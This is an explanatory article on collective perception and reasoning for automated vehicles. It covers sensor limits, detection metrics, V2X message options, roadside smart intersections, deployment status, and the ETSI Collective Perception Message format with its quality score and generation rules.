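# Collective reasoning for autonomous vehicles: how cars and intersections share and weigh what they detect

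## What one vehicle cannot see, and what others can tell it

In collective perception, vehicles exchange data by radio with each other and with roadside equipment about the objects they detect. Some of the literature calls this cooperative or collaborative perception. A car that has detected a cyclist sends out the cyclist's position, speed and type. Other cars add the cyclist to their own picture of the road, even if their sensors have no line of sight to that spot. In collective reasoning, a car decides which reports to use, how much weight to give each when they conflict, and whether to brake for an object that its own sensors never detected.

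*Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, 2023) describes four cars and a pedestrian at an intersection. Car 1 is closest to the pedestrian and has the best viewing angle, while Car 4 is farthest away and has the worst. Of the two cars in between, Car 2 has the better angle and Car 3 is closer, so neither is clearly better placed. If a delivery van, which is not in Saidi's example, were parked at the kerb, it could hide the pedestrian from Cars 3 and 4. Car 1 would still detect the pedestrian easily. Car 2 would have a clear view but from a distance, so it might or might not register a person. Car 4 would be heading for the crosswalk while its sensors showed only a van and an empty road.

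### How a car detects a pedestrian, and how it fails to

A camera records light, and a neural network finds people and vehicles in the image. Cameras are cheap and good at telling one kind of object from another, but each covers a limited field and measures distance only indirectly. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes, and the shift in an echo's frequency gives the object's speed directly. Radar works better than a camera in bad weather, but its angular resolution is coarse, so two people standing side by side can merge into one echo. Lidar times laser pulses to produce a cloud of points, each with a precise position in three dimensions, but it costs much more. Connected automated vehicles typically combine all three, according to *VALISENS* (2025), a paper on one such multi-sensor system. A program called a detector turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a box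 giving its position and size, a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence score.

The van in the scene obstructs all of Car 4's sensors at once, a problem called occlusion. Light and laser pulses do not pass through the van, and radar gets at best a faint echo from around or beneath it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 106 papers, identifies occlusion and long range as limits that onboard sensors can hardly overcome alone. Distance has a more gradual effect because laser beams spread over a wider area, so a distant pedestrian returns far fewer points than a near one. Viewing angle matters because a sensor registers only the near side of an object. From directly behind, a car appears as a flat rectangle, and its length has to be guessed. Rain, fog and snow remove some of the signal and add false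 returns. Even when the sensor data is good, the detector may misclassify what it detects, for example by taking the pedestrian for a signpost.

### Measuring the gaps

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision (AP). They run the detector on scenes in which people have labelled every object, and they count a detection as correct if its box overlaps a labelled box by at least a set fraction, commonly 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The fraction is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Two quantities follow:

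precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

Each detection has a confidence score, and researchers can choose the minimum score a detection needs to count. Lowering this threshold includes more real objects, so recall rises, but it also includes more false ones, so precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a scene has four objects and the detector returns four boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when recall reaches 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.75 when recall reaches 0.75. The detector misses the fourth object, which therefore adds nothing to the area, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 69%. Researchers often average AP over object classes and call the result mean average precision (mAP).

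Because precision cannot exceed 1, a detector with an AP of 24% has found at least 24% of the objects. It may have found many more, along with many false detections.

Detection gets worse with distance. *LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for a lidar detector working alone on recordings from real intersections. At an overlap of 0.5, its AP is 77.2 for near objects, 72.5 at middle distance and 51.1 for far ones. The type of object matters even more. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (Zhao, Tang and Zhang, 2026) reports results for a widely used detector on another set of real recordings, with an AP of 64.8 for vehicles, 32.7 for trucks and 23.4 for pedestrians. Pedestrians, who matter most in the four-car scene, were therefore the hardest of the three for this detector, even though it combined data from several viewpoints.

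The natural measure of occlusion is how much of the road a car's sensors reach. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) simulated a roundabout, divided it into a grid and counted the cells in view. One car covered about 24% of the area, three cars that shared their observations covered 64%, and six covered 86%. Six cars also detected more of the occupied cells than one car did, which raised recall from 0.82 to 0.94. But their combined errors lowered precision from 0.94 to 0.87, so about one in eight of the cells they marked as occupied was empty.

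The most striking result involves weather. In *Environment-aware Development of Robust Vision-based Cooperative Perception Systems*, Volk, von Bernuth and Bringmann (2019) simulated driving with cameras as the only sensors and added physically modelled rain, including falling streaks and drops on the windshield. Each car detected objects in its own images, and some cars sent their lists of objects to the others. The researchers compared what one car detected alone with its results after adding the lists it received. They required an overlap of only 30% between a detected object and the real one, because 3D positions are hard to estimate from a camera image. The table gives mean average precision in per cent.

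| Simulated scene | Dry, alone | Dry, shared | Rain of 80 mm/h, alone | Rain of 80 mm/h, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 40% of the other cars sending | 10.63 | 28.27 | 0.00 | 24.00 |
| Intersection, 40% of the other cars sending | 15.86 | 32.98 | 10.25 | 23.58 |
| Rural road, one of two other cars sending | 32.17 | 37.83 | 2.00 | 32.50 |

On the highway in a simulated cloudburst, a car on its own scored zero, and the same car with reports from others scored 24%. This is partly because rain hardly affects the radio link, even when it is heavy enough to ruin the camera image. *CoLD Fusion* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2023) later cited this result as one about dense fog, but the simulated weather was rain, and the original paper mentions fog only as future work.

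I think the result applies less to the pedestrian than the zero in the table, taken alone, suggests.

Each message also included the sender's own position, so some of the gain came from cars reporting where they were. On the rural road, one of the two cars to be detected was the sender. A pedestrian carries no transmitter and appears in the shared picture only if a car's sensors detect them. Volk and colleagues attribute the detector's collapse partly to its training on images taken in dry weather. A car with radar would also have had another source of data.

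Bad weather also affects the sensors of the vehicles and intersections that share data. In *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with 22,642 correct detections by a lidar system that combined two viewpoints in clear weather, then simulated fog and snow. When they changed only the laser returns inside the detected vehicles' bounding boxes, the system lost 9,703 of the detections in fog and 4,739 in snow. When they changed only the returns around the vehicles, it lost 5,774 in fog and 10,092 in snow. Snow could therefore make the system miss a car even when the laser returns from that car were unchanged. Such evidence is still limited. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) describes bad weather as mostly unaddressed in research on collective perception, chiefly for lack of datasets.

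### What a sender can send

The radio link is called V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, and connects vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. Any vehicle or roadside unit can send data to any vehicle in radio range. Car 1 could send Car 4 its raw sensor data, such as lidar points. It could instead send features, the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes from the raw data as an intermediate step in detecting objects. Or it could finish the detection itself and send object reports, each with one object's position, speed, class and stated accuracy.

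These messages differ enormously in size. Yang and colleagues report that one message of raw lidar points takes about 1.0 to 2.4 megabytes, uncompressed features take 8 megabytes, and their own system's compressed features take 128 kilobytes. A list of up to 150 object boxes takes at most 5.4 kilobytes. At ten messages a second, each sender needs more than 600 megabits per second for uncompressed features and less than half a megabit per second for boxes. On these figures, features need less bandwidth than raw data only after compression, although reviews, including that of Wan and colleagues, usually place them between raw data and object reports. Boxes can be made much smaller. Bae and Ahn (2026), in *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations*, reduce each box to its centre, width, length, heading and confidence, and need 120 bytes per sender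 per frame.

A message must be small enough to send, and the receiver must also be able to interpret it. This is difficult with features because their meaning depends on the network that produced them and on details such as the number of laser beams and the resolution of the grid. Manufacturers that develop their systems independently will generally produce feature arrays that do not correspond. When Hu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the parties different detection models in *Communication-Efficient Multi-Agent 3D Detection via Hybrid Collaboration*, feature sharing did worse than a single vehicle working alone. Points and boxes do not have this problem, since any software that knows the coordinate system can interpret a position in metres. Hu and colleagues therefore send boxes first and add raw points only for objects whose position is uncertain.

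In Bae and Ahn's method, senders share only boxes, and the receiver's own network converts them into the kind of features it already uses. Across 64 test cases with sender configurations that were not in the training data, this beat the best earlier method by about 36% in relative terms at the strict overlap threshold of 0.7.

Object reports, however, give the receiver the sender's conclusion without the evidence for it. If Car 2's detector mistakes the pedestrian for a signpost, Car 4 receives a report of a signpost, without the pixels or points that could reveal the mistake. The gain in accuracy can also be small. On one set of real recordings, Yang and colleagues report a mean average precision of 33.6 for a vehicle alone, 35.1 with shared boxes and 45.0 with their compressed features. All parties in that comparison used the same type of network, though, and a car cannot count on that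 when it meets an unfamiliar vehicle at an intersection.

The standards bodies ETSI, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, built their message standards on object reports, partly because of what researchers studied first. According to Wan and colleagues, early research concentrated on object-level information and on keeping messages from congesting the channel, and the standards grew out of that work. Computer-vision researchers broadened the field later. The recent experiments also support a practical reason for the choice. A manufacturer can replace its sensors or its detector without consulting anyone, as long as the output is still a list of objects.

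Sharing cannot help a car that has no partner in range, so an average gain is a poor guide to what such a car can detect. Zhao and colleagues put the gain from sharing at 7 to 15 points of accuracy on real recordings, mostly from systems that share features. In one part of their data, however, 27% of frames had no partner within 70 metres, while in another part almost every frame had one. They also cite a measurement from a large real road corridor where only about 6% of vehicles were connected.

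### Statements, beliefs and decisions

Conflicting reports are easier to reason about when they are broken down into statements, which are claims about the road scene that are true or false. Saidi gives the examples "an object has been detected" and "distance to this object is less than 500 m". Logicians would call these propositions or predicates. A belief is a stored value, true or false, that one vehicle gives to a statement and that other software can read.

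Both examples need rewording before two cars can compare their beliefs. A pedestrian can be less than 500 m from Car 1 and more than 500 m from Car 4, so the cars can disagree about the distance and both be right. They have to measure from a common point, such as the stop line, and refer to the same object. Likewise, "an object has been detected" can be true of Car 1's sensors and false of Car 4's without any conflict. "A pedestrian is on the crosswalk" is a claim about the road, so if one car says it is true and another says it is false, one of them is wrong.

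Saidi defines a failure as an error in one system's information compared with the rest of the group, for instance through misclassification. This makes some sense, since no car on the road has the labelled truth that researchers use to score detectors. But in the earlier scene, the van hides the pedestrian from Cars 3 and 4. If Car 2's detector also misses the pedestrian at long range, and all three cars treat the absence of a detection as "false", then Car 1 would be counted as the failure even though it is right. Saidi recognises the general problem and warns that more knowledge in the group does not automatically mean better knowledge.

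Saidi also separates building knowledge together from making decisions together, and notes that a group can do one without the other. If Car 1 reports the pedestrian and Car 4 brakes, the two cars have shared knowledge of the scene, but the decision to brake came from Car 4's own planning software. A different car might have used the same report to slow down gently. To decide together, the cars would have to agree on a manoeuvre, such as who crosses first, and each would then depend on the others to keep to it. Sharing an object report requires no such agreement, and Car 1 does not need to know which cars receive its report or how they respond.

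## What sensors at an intersection add

The van in the four-car scene hides the crosswalk from Cars 3 and 4, and another van may well park in the same place tomorrow. A city that knows of such a spot can mount sensors on a pole beside it and send object reports to every connected car that approaches. Engineers call this a smart intersection. Its reports have the same form as Car 1's, but the pole is there all day, while Car 1 can help only if it is there and has a radio.

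### From the pole to the broadcast

Cables connect the sensors to a roadside computer. The computer detects objects in the data from each sensor and links successive detections of an object into a track, which records the object's speed and direction under a constant identification number. It then merges different sensors' tracks of the same object and sends the merged list as a message to the roadside unit, which broadcasts it. *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, compares the arrangement to a mobile phone network because each roadside system covers its own area. A roadside system also has more space than a car for large sensors that use a lot of power.

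Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation, set up one such site at a public intersection in Dresden to protect pedestrians and cyclists. *The Fraunhofer CCIT Smart Intersection* (Klöppel-Gersdorf and Trauzettel, 2021) describes two kinds of message that the site sends. Collective Perception Messages (CPMs), the European standard format, carry object reports, and separate messages warn of hazards. A second radio link at much higher frequencies carries large amounts of data, such as detailed maps.

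*VALISENS* describes an intersection in Dresden whose main lidar has 64 layers, all aimed below the horizon, where the traffic is. *A9 Intersection Dataset* (2023) reports a range of 120 m and an accuracy of 1.5 to 10 cm for the same type of lidar, mounted 7 m above an intersection near Munich. A lidar this high misses the ground around its own pole, so the Dresden intersection has a second one to cover that area. It also has several radars, each facing a different road, and six thermal cameras, one of which also records ordinary colour images.

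All these sensors use the roadside unit's clock, and their positions are measured from one common point at the intersection. When the computer merges tracks, it gives the most weight to the cameras for an object's class, the lidar for its shape and the radar for its speed. It then recalculates the probability that each object exists and drops objects whose probability is below a threshold. A receiver therefore gets one report for each remaining pedestrian and cannot recover detections that fell just below the threshold.

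### What the measurements support

*VALISENS* reports that cooperation improves awareness of pedestrians by up to 18% over a vehicle's own sensing. That figure comes from a public dataset recorded elsewhere, on which average precision for pedestrians rose from 55.57 to 65.75. Combining the vehicle's own lidar and camera had already raised it to 65.25, so the roadside data added only half a point.

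The pole could still be useful. An average over all pedestrians includes the many whom the car could detect anyway, and they would dilute a large gain for the few behind a van. But the 18% is not evidence of such a gain.

Other results concern single parts of the system. The project took a mobile platform with the same lidars to three intersections, where the best of three detectors scored an average precision of 58.4 for cars, 30.1 for cyclists and 23.1 for pedestrians, so pedestrians are hard to detect from the roadside too. Thermal cameras help. At night, adding thermal images to colour images raised one detector's average recall for pedestrians from 37.8 to 45.3. By day, it raised recall from 46.4 to 50.4, but precision across all classes fell by about three points.

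The messages are small. *VALISENS* gives their data rate as 33 kilobytes per second in its text but 33 kilobits per second in a table. The longest measured radio ranges required a clear line of sight, and a truck in the way can shorten the range considerably. A vehicle that hides a pedestrian may therefore also weaken the signal carrying the message about that pedestrian.

### What a fixed viewpoint gains

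The obvious advantage of a sensor at an intersection is its height. A sensor 2 m up on a car's roof cannot see over a 2.5 m tall van to the road behind it, but a sensor 7 m up on a pole 20 m from the van can. The van still hides about 11 m of road surface directly behind it from the pole sensor, but the sensor can see the head of a 1.7 m tall pedestrian who is at least 3.6 m behind the van. It cannot see a pedestrian standing right behind the van.

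Raising a lidar also enlarges the blind zone below it. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) raised lidars from 1.5 m to 2.5 m above the road. This shortened the shadows behind objects but increased the radius of the blind zone from 3.24 m to 5.40 m. At 7 m, a lidar with the same lowest beam angle would have a blind radius of about 15 m, enough to cover a crosswalk next to the pole. The total number of beams was a poor guide to performance. An 80-beam and a 128-beam lidar did about equally well because their downward beams were almost identical, and beams that pass over a target don't help detect it.

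A fixed sensor also has a known position. Car 1 must estimate its own position before it can report the pedestrian's, and any error in the first estimate carries over to the second. A pole's position needs to be measured only once, at least in principle. *CoInfra* (2025) describes 14 sensor stations with overlapping views, mounted about 7.5 m up on light poles at the University of Waterloo in Canada. To place the stations on a common map, the team used printed markers whose positions an automated shuttle had measured with its precise positioning system.

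Each beam of a fixed lidar hits the same wall or patch of asphalt thousands of times an hour, so a computer can store the usual distance for that beam and treat a markedly different return as something new. *Beam-Wise Statistical Background Subtraction for Static Roadside LiDAR* (2026) studies this method, which isolates moving road users without manual labels, though a lack of suitable test data has hampered its evaluation. Parked vehicles are difficult for any such method, because the software must either keep treating a van that stays for an hour as new or add it to the background.

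The view is also continuous, so by the time Car 4 comes within radio range, the intersection may have tracked the pedestrian for several seconds, and its first report can include a reliable speed. Constant observation of a public place raises privacy concerns, but lidar raises fewer than cameras do. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), this should make permanent monitoring easier for regulators and the public to accept. Lidar also copes well with changes in light, though bad weather affects it on a pole as it does on a car.

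### What it brings with it

A camera mounted on a pole at an intersection can still move. Du, He and Lu (2026), in *RECO*, list heat expansion, structural deformation and remounting as causes of lasting shifts, and vibration from heavy trucks as a cause of brief ones. Distance estimates based on the point where an object touches the ground are very sensitive to camera tilt. For a camera 7 m up, a tilt of a tenth of a degree shifts the estimated position of a pedestrian 30 m away by about 24 cm, and that of one 100 m away by about 2.5 m, which is enough to place a person standing on the kerb in the traffic lane.

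Software can partly compensate for this. When Du and colleagues retrained six detectors and simulated small random sideways turns of the camera, average precision for cars at medium difficulty ranged from 26.6 to 63.0 across the detectors. But someone still has to notice and correct a lasting shift, and a roadside camera cannot return to a workshop for calibration as a car can. *MamV2XCalib* (2025) proposes using lidar data from passing vehicles to recalibrate the camera on site. This is clever, but the intersection then depends on data from the cars it is meant to help.

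A fixed sensor's blind spots also persist, whereas a car that cannot see past a tree will be somewhere else in two seconds. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports that at a test site on the University of Alberta campus, gaps behind vegetation and light poles lasted through every frame of the recordings. The researchers had mounted their lidar on an existing structure, which is cheap, but such structures are seldom in the best places for a sensor. A permanent gap is easy to map, though, and the intersection can tell cars where it is.

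Dirt is a more ordinary problem. In *VALISENS*, leaves on a camera lens cut mean average precision from 0.65 to 0.28. The project's monitoring software classified faults from the camera image correctly more than 97% of the time, so a site can often detect a fault, but a technician still has to clean the lens.

I think the most serious drawback is that every car relying on a roadside unit shares its failures. If two cars each miss one pedestrian in ten, for unrelated reasons, together they miss only one in a hundred. But if ten cars rely on a single roadside unit that misses one in ten, they all miss the same person, and sharing detections with each other does not help.

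### Letting the garage do the detecting

Automated valet parking is an extreme case of this dependence. A driver leaves the car in a drop-off area at Stuttgart Airport's P6 parking garage and starts the manoeuvre from a phone app. According to Bosch's *World first*, a press release on the system's approval in 2022, sensors in the garage monitor the car's path and surroundings and supply the information needed to guide it. The car, a Mercedes-Benz, turns that information into driving manoeuvres. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops until the route is clear. An earlier account, Mercedes-Benz's *Bosch and Daimler obtain approval for driverless parking without human supervision*, describes what the car receives as commands. This involves little collective reasoning, because the car follows instructions based on what the garage detects.

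German regulators approved the system at SAE Level 4, which means the car drives itself without human supervision under defined conditions. The approval applied only in one garage and only to certain S-Class and EQS cars built since July 2022.

A garage is easier for automated driving than a street, chiefly because stopping in a garage is almost always safe. The car is empty and slow, and nobody is following it at 50 km/h, so if the system detects an obstacle that isn't there, the result is only a short delay. On a street, braking suddenly for such a false detection can cause a collision. The garage system also checks that the way to the booked space is clear before it takes control, which an intersection can't do for a car already on its way. The roof keeps off rain and leaves, and one operator is in charge of the whole building. Such a garage can still have other traffic. Bosch's *Stuttgart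 airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking* describes a camera system designed to detect lanes and obstacles in a garage that ordinary drivers also use.

In 2023 Bosch and the garage operator APCOA agreed to equip 15 more German garages with up to 200 spaces each, for a total of at most 3,000.

### Who sends object reports in late 2026

The number of roadside units is a poor measure of how common object reports are. A unit wired to a traffic light can broadcast how long the light will stay green without a camera, lidar or detector, but object reports require all the equipment described above. A large volume of radio traffic is also weak evidence of object reports. *V2AIX* (2024) recorded more than 285,000 standard European messages on public roads, but one of the main types of these messages is the Cooperative Awareness Message, in which a vehicle reports its own position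 and movement.

In Europe, the well-documented senders of object reports are research sites, many of them in Germany. Besides Dresden, Ingolstadt has a test field with 22 sensor masts, according to THI's *Forschungsprojekt IN2Lab erfolgreich abgeschlossen*, a notice from the city's technical university. A central server there merges the sensor data into "global object lists", which roadside units send to a test vehicle. Only three of the eleven masts in the western part have V2X radios. Ulm University's *Infrastructure Sensors for Connected Driving* describes a pilot site at a public junction, which the university uses partly to study how reliable communicated information is. At a trade fair in Hamburg in 2021, Fraunhofer and its partners demonstrated a partially automated car that stopped in mid-turn for pedestrians and cyclists and drove on when the road was clear, according to Fraunhofer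 CCIT's *ITS World Congress 2021*.

China has built far more, with over 11,000 intelligent roadside units by early 2026, according to 范 (2026), in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* on plans to make vehicle radios compulsory. The article does not separate units that send object reports from those that send signal timing, so 11,000 is an upper limit on the number that send object reports. Twenty pilot cities have installed roadside sensors as well as radios, and the system in Beijing's Yizhuang district covers 60 square kilometres. Li Keqiang, chief scientist of the national centre for connected vehicles, expects the services to reach production cars through apps and dashboard displays in 2026 and to connect with automated driving systems in 2027.

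Evidence from the other two countries is thinner. 范 reports a national deployment plan for V2X in the United States but does not say how many intersections send object reports. Japan is still working on standards for the cellular version of V2X, but at a trade show in October 2026, Nissan, Subaru and Toyota demonstrated systems that link cars with road infrastructure (Chiang 2026, *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving*).

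### Should automated driving depend on the road?

Chiang presents the Japanese demonstrations as a strategic alternative to relying only on artificial intelligence in the vehicle. Tesla is the best-known company taking the vehicle-only approach. Its driverless taxi service opened in Miami, its fifth metropolitan market, in July 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. To expand to a new city, Tesla needs cars and permits, but it does not need the city council to install poles for sensors.

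The strongest argument for using only onboard sensors is the limited coverage of roadside ones. A car also has to drive on roads without them, so carmakers can't remove any onboard sensors just because some intersections have their own. Full coverage would take a lot of hardware. RWTH Aachen's *Roadside Infrastructure* lists 46 stations along a 2.4 km urban circuit, about one every 50 m. Each has two lidars and two cameras, for a total of 92 lidars. A test field is probably denser than a working system would need, but even at a tenth of that density, a large city would need thousands of lidars and people to keep them clean and aligned.

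Supporters of road equipment reply that better software cannot let a car's sensors see past a van that blocks their view. One pole can serve every connected car that passes, including those with human drivers, so its cost per car could be small at a busy junction. That depends on cars having the radio, and by 范's figures only 4.03% of new passenger cars in China came with one as standard in the first half of 2026. The share of all cars on the road must be lower still. Some carmakers see little reason to pay for a feature that sells fewer cars than a big screen does. A manager at a company that makes the radios told the newspaper that they now cost very little, which may be true, but the company has an interest in saying so.

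Governments can break this deadlock by requiring vehicles to have the radio. A Chinese draft standard would require it in new commercial buses and trucks 25 months after the standard takes effect, and India plans to require it in all new motor vehicles from October 2028. These mandates would not pay for the sensors on the poles. 拾元 (2025), in *2025车路云一体化年终总结*, a Chinese review of the year, describes an industry expanding fast amid doubts about its commercial prospects, with 5,000 km of road covered in the city of Wuxi alone.

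When cars and intersections share what they detect, vehicle manufacturers, infrastructure operators and communication providers would all bear some responsibility for an accident. For this reason, Fraunhofer CCIT's *Smart Intersection* calls for records of the data traffic that would stand up in court. A company that relies only on its own sensors has a simpler legal case and more control over possible failures.

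The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the van at the crosswalk. A car using only its own sensors can pass the van safely by slowing down until it could stop for anyone who steps out. The pole would mostly let that car go faster, but only if the car can trust the pole's report that nobody is there. Using the pole only as an extra warning requires much less trust. If the warning fails to arrive, the car is no worse off than it was without the pole, provided that it still drives as cautiously as it did before.

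## How an observation becomes a message

The pole at the crosswalk can help Car 4 only if the car's software can interpret what the pole sends, including any report that the crosswalk is empty. ETSI's technical specification *Collective Perception Service* (TS 103 324, 2023) sets out what a Collective Perception Message (CPM) contains and when vehicles and roadside units send it. The June 2023 edition, V2.1.1, appears to be the latest, as the standards catalogue GlobalSpec still listed the 2023 edition as the most current in mid-2026.

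### The parts of the message

Suppose Car 1 has detected the pedestrian, the parked van and two moving cars. Its message begins with a header containing the format version, the message type and an identification number for Car 1. This number is temporary because a permanent one would let anyone with a receiver follow the car across the city. When Car 1 changes its number, it also renumbers every object and reports them all as new, so receivers have to use the objects' positions to work out that the "new" pedestrian is the same one as before. Car 1 also signs the message digitally.

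A reference time and a reference position come next, which receivers need to interpret the other times and places in the message. For a car, the reference position is the point on the ground below the middle of its front edge. A roadside unit can choose any point. Car 1 adds the direction its body points, because it describes its sensors' fields of view relative to its body. A roadside unit can instead refer to a digital map of the intersection, which also lets it state which lane an object is in.

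At least once a second, Car 1 includes in its messages a description of its sensors, giving each sensor's type and usually the area it covers. If the actual coverage differs from this description, Car 1 adds perception regions, which are areas with their own stated confidence.

The object list starts with the total number of objects Car 1 is currently tracking, which can be higher than the number it reports. Each object report must contain an identification number, a measurement time and a position. Speed, acceleration, orientation, size and class are optional.

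The measurement time is an offset from the reference time. If a camera recorded a car 80 ms before the reference time, and the car was travelling at 50 km/h, a receiver that ignored the offset would place it 1.1 m behind its actual position at the reference time. The position is a distance east and north of the reference position, so an error in the reference position shifts every object by the same amount.

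Car 1 can list several possible classes for an object, with a confidence for each, as long as the confidences total no more than 100%. This helps in the earlier example, where a detector mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost. The detector can report both classes if it assigns some confidence to each, although it will still report only the signpost if it assigns high confidence to that class alone.

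### Accuracy, and what it costs to state it

For each position, speed or other measure of movement, Car 1 must report an accuracy at the 95% confidence level. If it reports the pedestrian 12.0 m to the east with an accuracy of 0.6 m, the reported accuracy means a 95% chance that the true distance is between 11.4 and 12.6 m. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.31 m. Receivers need that figure to merge Car 1's report with others. They cannot check it from the message, because Car 1's software produces both the position and the stated accuracy.

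Errors to the east and to the north are often linked. A camera facing north-east measures direction well and distance badly, so if it places a pedestrian too far east, it probably places them too far north as well. Car 1 can describe such links by adding correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1. The receiver then calculates the covariance matrix, a table that describes the size and shape of the uncertainty:

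Σ = D P D

D is a matrix with the standard deviations on its diagonal, and P contains the correlations. With standard deviations of 0.31 m in both directions and a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.43 m along the camera's line of sight and only 0.10 m across it. Without the correlation, the receiver would have to assume 0.31 m in every direction. The difference could determine whether the receiver can rule out that the pedestrian is on the kerb.

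This detail uses a lot of radio capacity. *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (Lyu, Noor-A-Rahim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Xhoxhi and Schiegg that CPMs on a highway would need 11.8 MHz of spectrum without optional fields and 53.5 MHz with all of them, both more than the 10 MHz channel assumed for these services. The survey attributes the high demand mainly to the optional covariance data. Senders therefore have the most reason to omit this data, even though it would help a receiver weigh conflicting positions.

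### The American message

The American counterpart is SAE International's J3224, *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), which defines a message that vehicles and roadside units use to describe the objects they have detected. BSI, the British standards body, still listed the 2022 edition as current in mid-2026. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) names this format in its research on protecting pedestrians and cyclists at intersections with traffic lights, and gives the example of a car that receives an alert about a hidden pedestrian.

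ETSI covers vehicles and roadside units in one specification, while SAE divides them, though not strictly, between two. GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE VRU Standards Development*, a summary of a document for a United Nations working group, describes J3224 as the standard for vehicles and its companion, J3224/1, as the one for roadside detection of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. SAE planned to publish the companion in August 2026. However, SAE's own description of J3224 already includes roadside units.

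SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) also classifies applications by the kind and accuracy of the information they need. ETSI requires a sender to state how accurate its information is but sets no minimum, so each receiver has to decide whether, for example, a position accurate to 3 m is good enough to justify braking.

### A score from 0 to 15

A sender can also attach a single score, called object perception quality, to each object. The score combines how long the sender has known about the object, how confident its detector has been and how regularly it has detected the object. ETSI based the score on a report by the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry group.

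The sender first computes a running average of the detection confidence:

new average = α × latest confidence + (1 − α) × previous average

ETSI recommends α = 0.5, so the latest measurement counts as much as all earlier ones together. The sender averages detection success in the same way, using 1 for each measurement that detected the object and 0 for each that missed it. It then calculates three ratings and their weighted average, rounding down each time:

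confidence rating = 15 × averaged confidence

success rating = 15 × averaged success

age rating = age in milliseconds / 100, up to a maximum of 15

quality = (w₁ × success rating + w₂ × confidence rating + w₃ × age rating) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The recommended weights are all 1. Suppose Car 1 first detected the pedestrian 800 ms ago, with an averaged confidence of 0.7 and an averaged success of 0.9. The age rating is 8, the confidence rating is 10 (rounded down from 10.5) and the success rating is 13 (rounded down from 13.5). Their average is 10.33, so the score is 10.

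Suppose Car 2's detector mistakes a reflection in a shop window for a pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.6. One frame later, when the object is 100 ms old, the detector repeats the mistake. The age rating is 1, the confidence rating is 9 and the success rating is 15, because the detector has not yet missed the supposed pedestrian. The score is 25 / 3, rounded down to 8. Under ETSI's default rules, a sender reports only objects that score above 3, so this one qualifies.

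The default threshold can't exclude any new detection, because the success rating of 15 gives a new object a score of 5 even with a confidence of zero. It also can't exclude an object first detected at least 1.2 seconds ago, because the age rating alone brings the score to at least 4. The threshold mainly removes recently detected objects that the detector has since lost. If the detector misses the reflection in the next two frames and the sender records a confidence of zero for each miss, the score falls to 4 and then to 2, and the reports stop. A sender's tracking software may well delete lost or doubtful objects earlier, but ETSI's threshold does not require it to.

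ETSI defines the score as a measure of the "estimated likelihood that a detected object exists", but the formula does not produce a probability. If the reflection lasts for two seconds and the detector's confidence rises to 0.9, the reflection's score reaches 14. A real child who has just run out from behind the van, detected with a confidence of 0.6, scores only 8, the same as the reflection did at first. The same confidence value can also mean different things on different systems. At 0.6, one manufacturer's detector may be right nine times out of ten and another's only half the time. Turning the score into a calibrated probability would require checking how often objects with each score turned out to be real, separately for each type of sender.

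### When a sender reports an object

A sender checks its list of objects at regular intervals, and ETSI calls each check a generation event. The interval is between 100 and 1,000 ms, though a roadside unit may need one as short as 50 ms for some uses. At each event the sender selects the objects that meet at least one condition for their type. If none do, it may send nothing.

| Type of object | Conditions under the default settings |
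|---|---|
| Vehicle or motorcyclist | It is new, or since the sender's last report of it, its position has changed by more than 4 m, its speed by more than 0.5 m/s or its direction of travel by at least 4 degrees, or 1 s has passed |
| Pedestrian, cyclist, animal, group of people or other object | It is new, or 500 ms have passed since the last report of any object of this type, in which case the sender should include all of them |

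A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 4 m in 288 ms. A sender that checks every 100 ms therefore reports it about every 300 ms, and reports the parked van once a second. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s takes 2.7 seconds to cover 4 m, so under the vehicle rules the sender would usually report them only once a second. The separate rule for pedestrians doubles that to twice a second. A 2019 draft included every detected pedestrian in every message, up to ten times a second.

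The rules for vehicles are simple, but they trigger reports even for changes that the receiver could have predicted. A car moving steadily in a straight line triggers a report every 4 m, although a receiver that knows its speed could work out its position. Lyu, Pesch and O'Driscoll (2026), in *The Value of Disagreement*, point out that noise can also trigger reports, because an unstable track can cross the limits repeatedly. If the estimated speed of the parked van jumps between 0 and 0.6 m/s, its sender may report it far more often than a van that it measures well.

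A receiver cannot rely on every sender following these rules. ETSI recommends them for vehicles but lets a sender use its own rules, and mentions roadside units as a case where that may make sense.

If the selected objects do not fit into one message, the sender splits them over several. With the usual settings, it ranks them by the sum of five numbers between 0 and 1, for perception quality, change in position, change in speed, change in direction and time since the last report. A steadily moving car with a quality of 14 that has covered 4.2 m in 300 ms scores about 1.68. A pedestrian with a quality of 10 who has walked 0.75 m in 500 ms scores about 1.20, so the car is reported first. The pedestrian is reported moments later, so the order matters only if the later message is delayed or lost. Still, it is odd that the ranking has no term for how vulnerable an object is.

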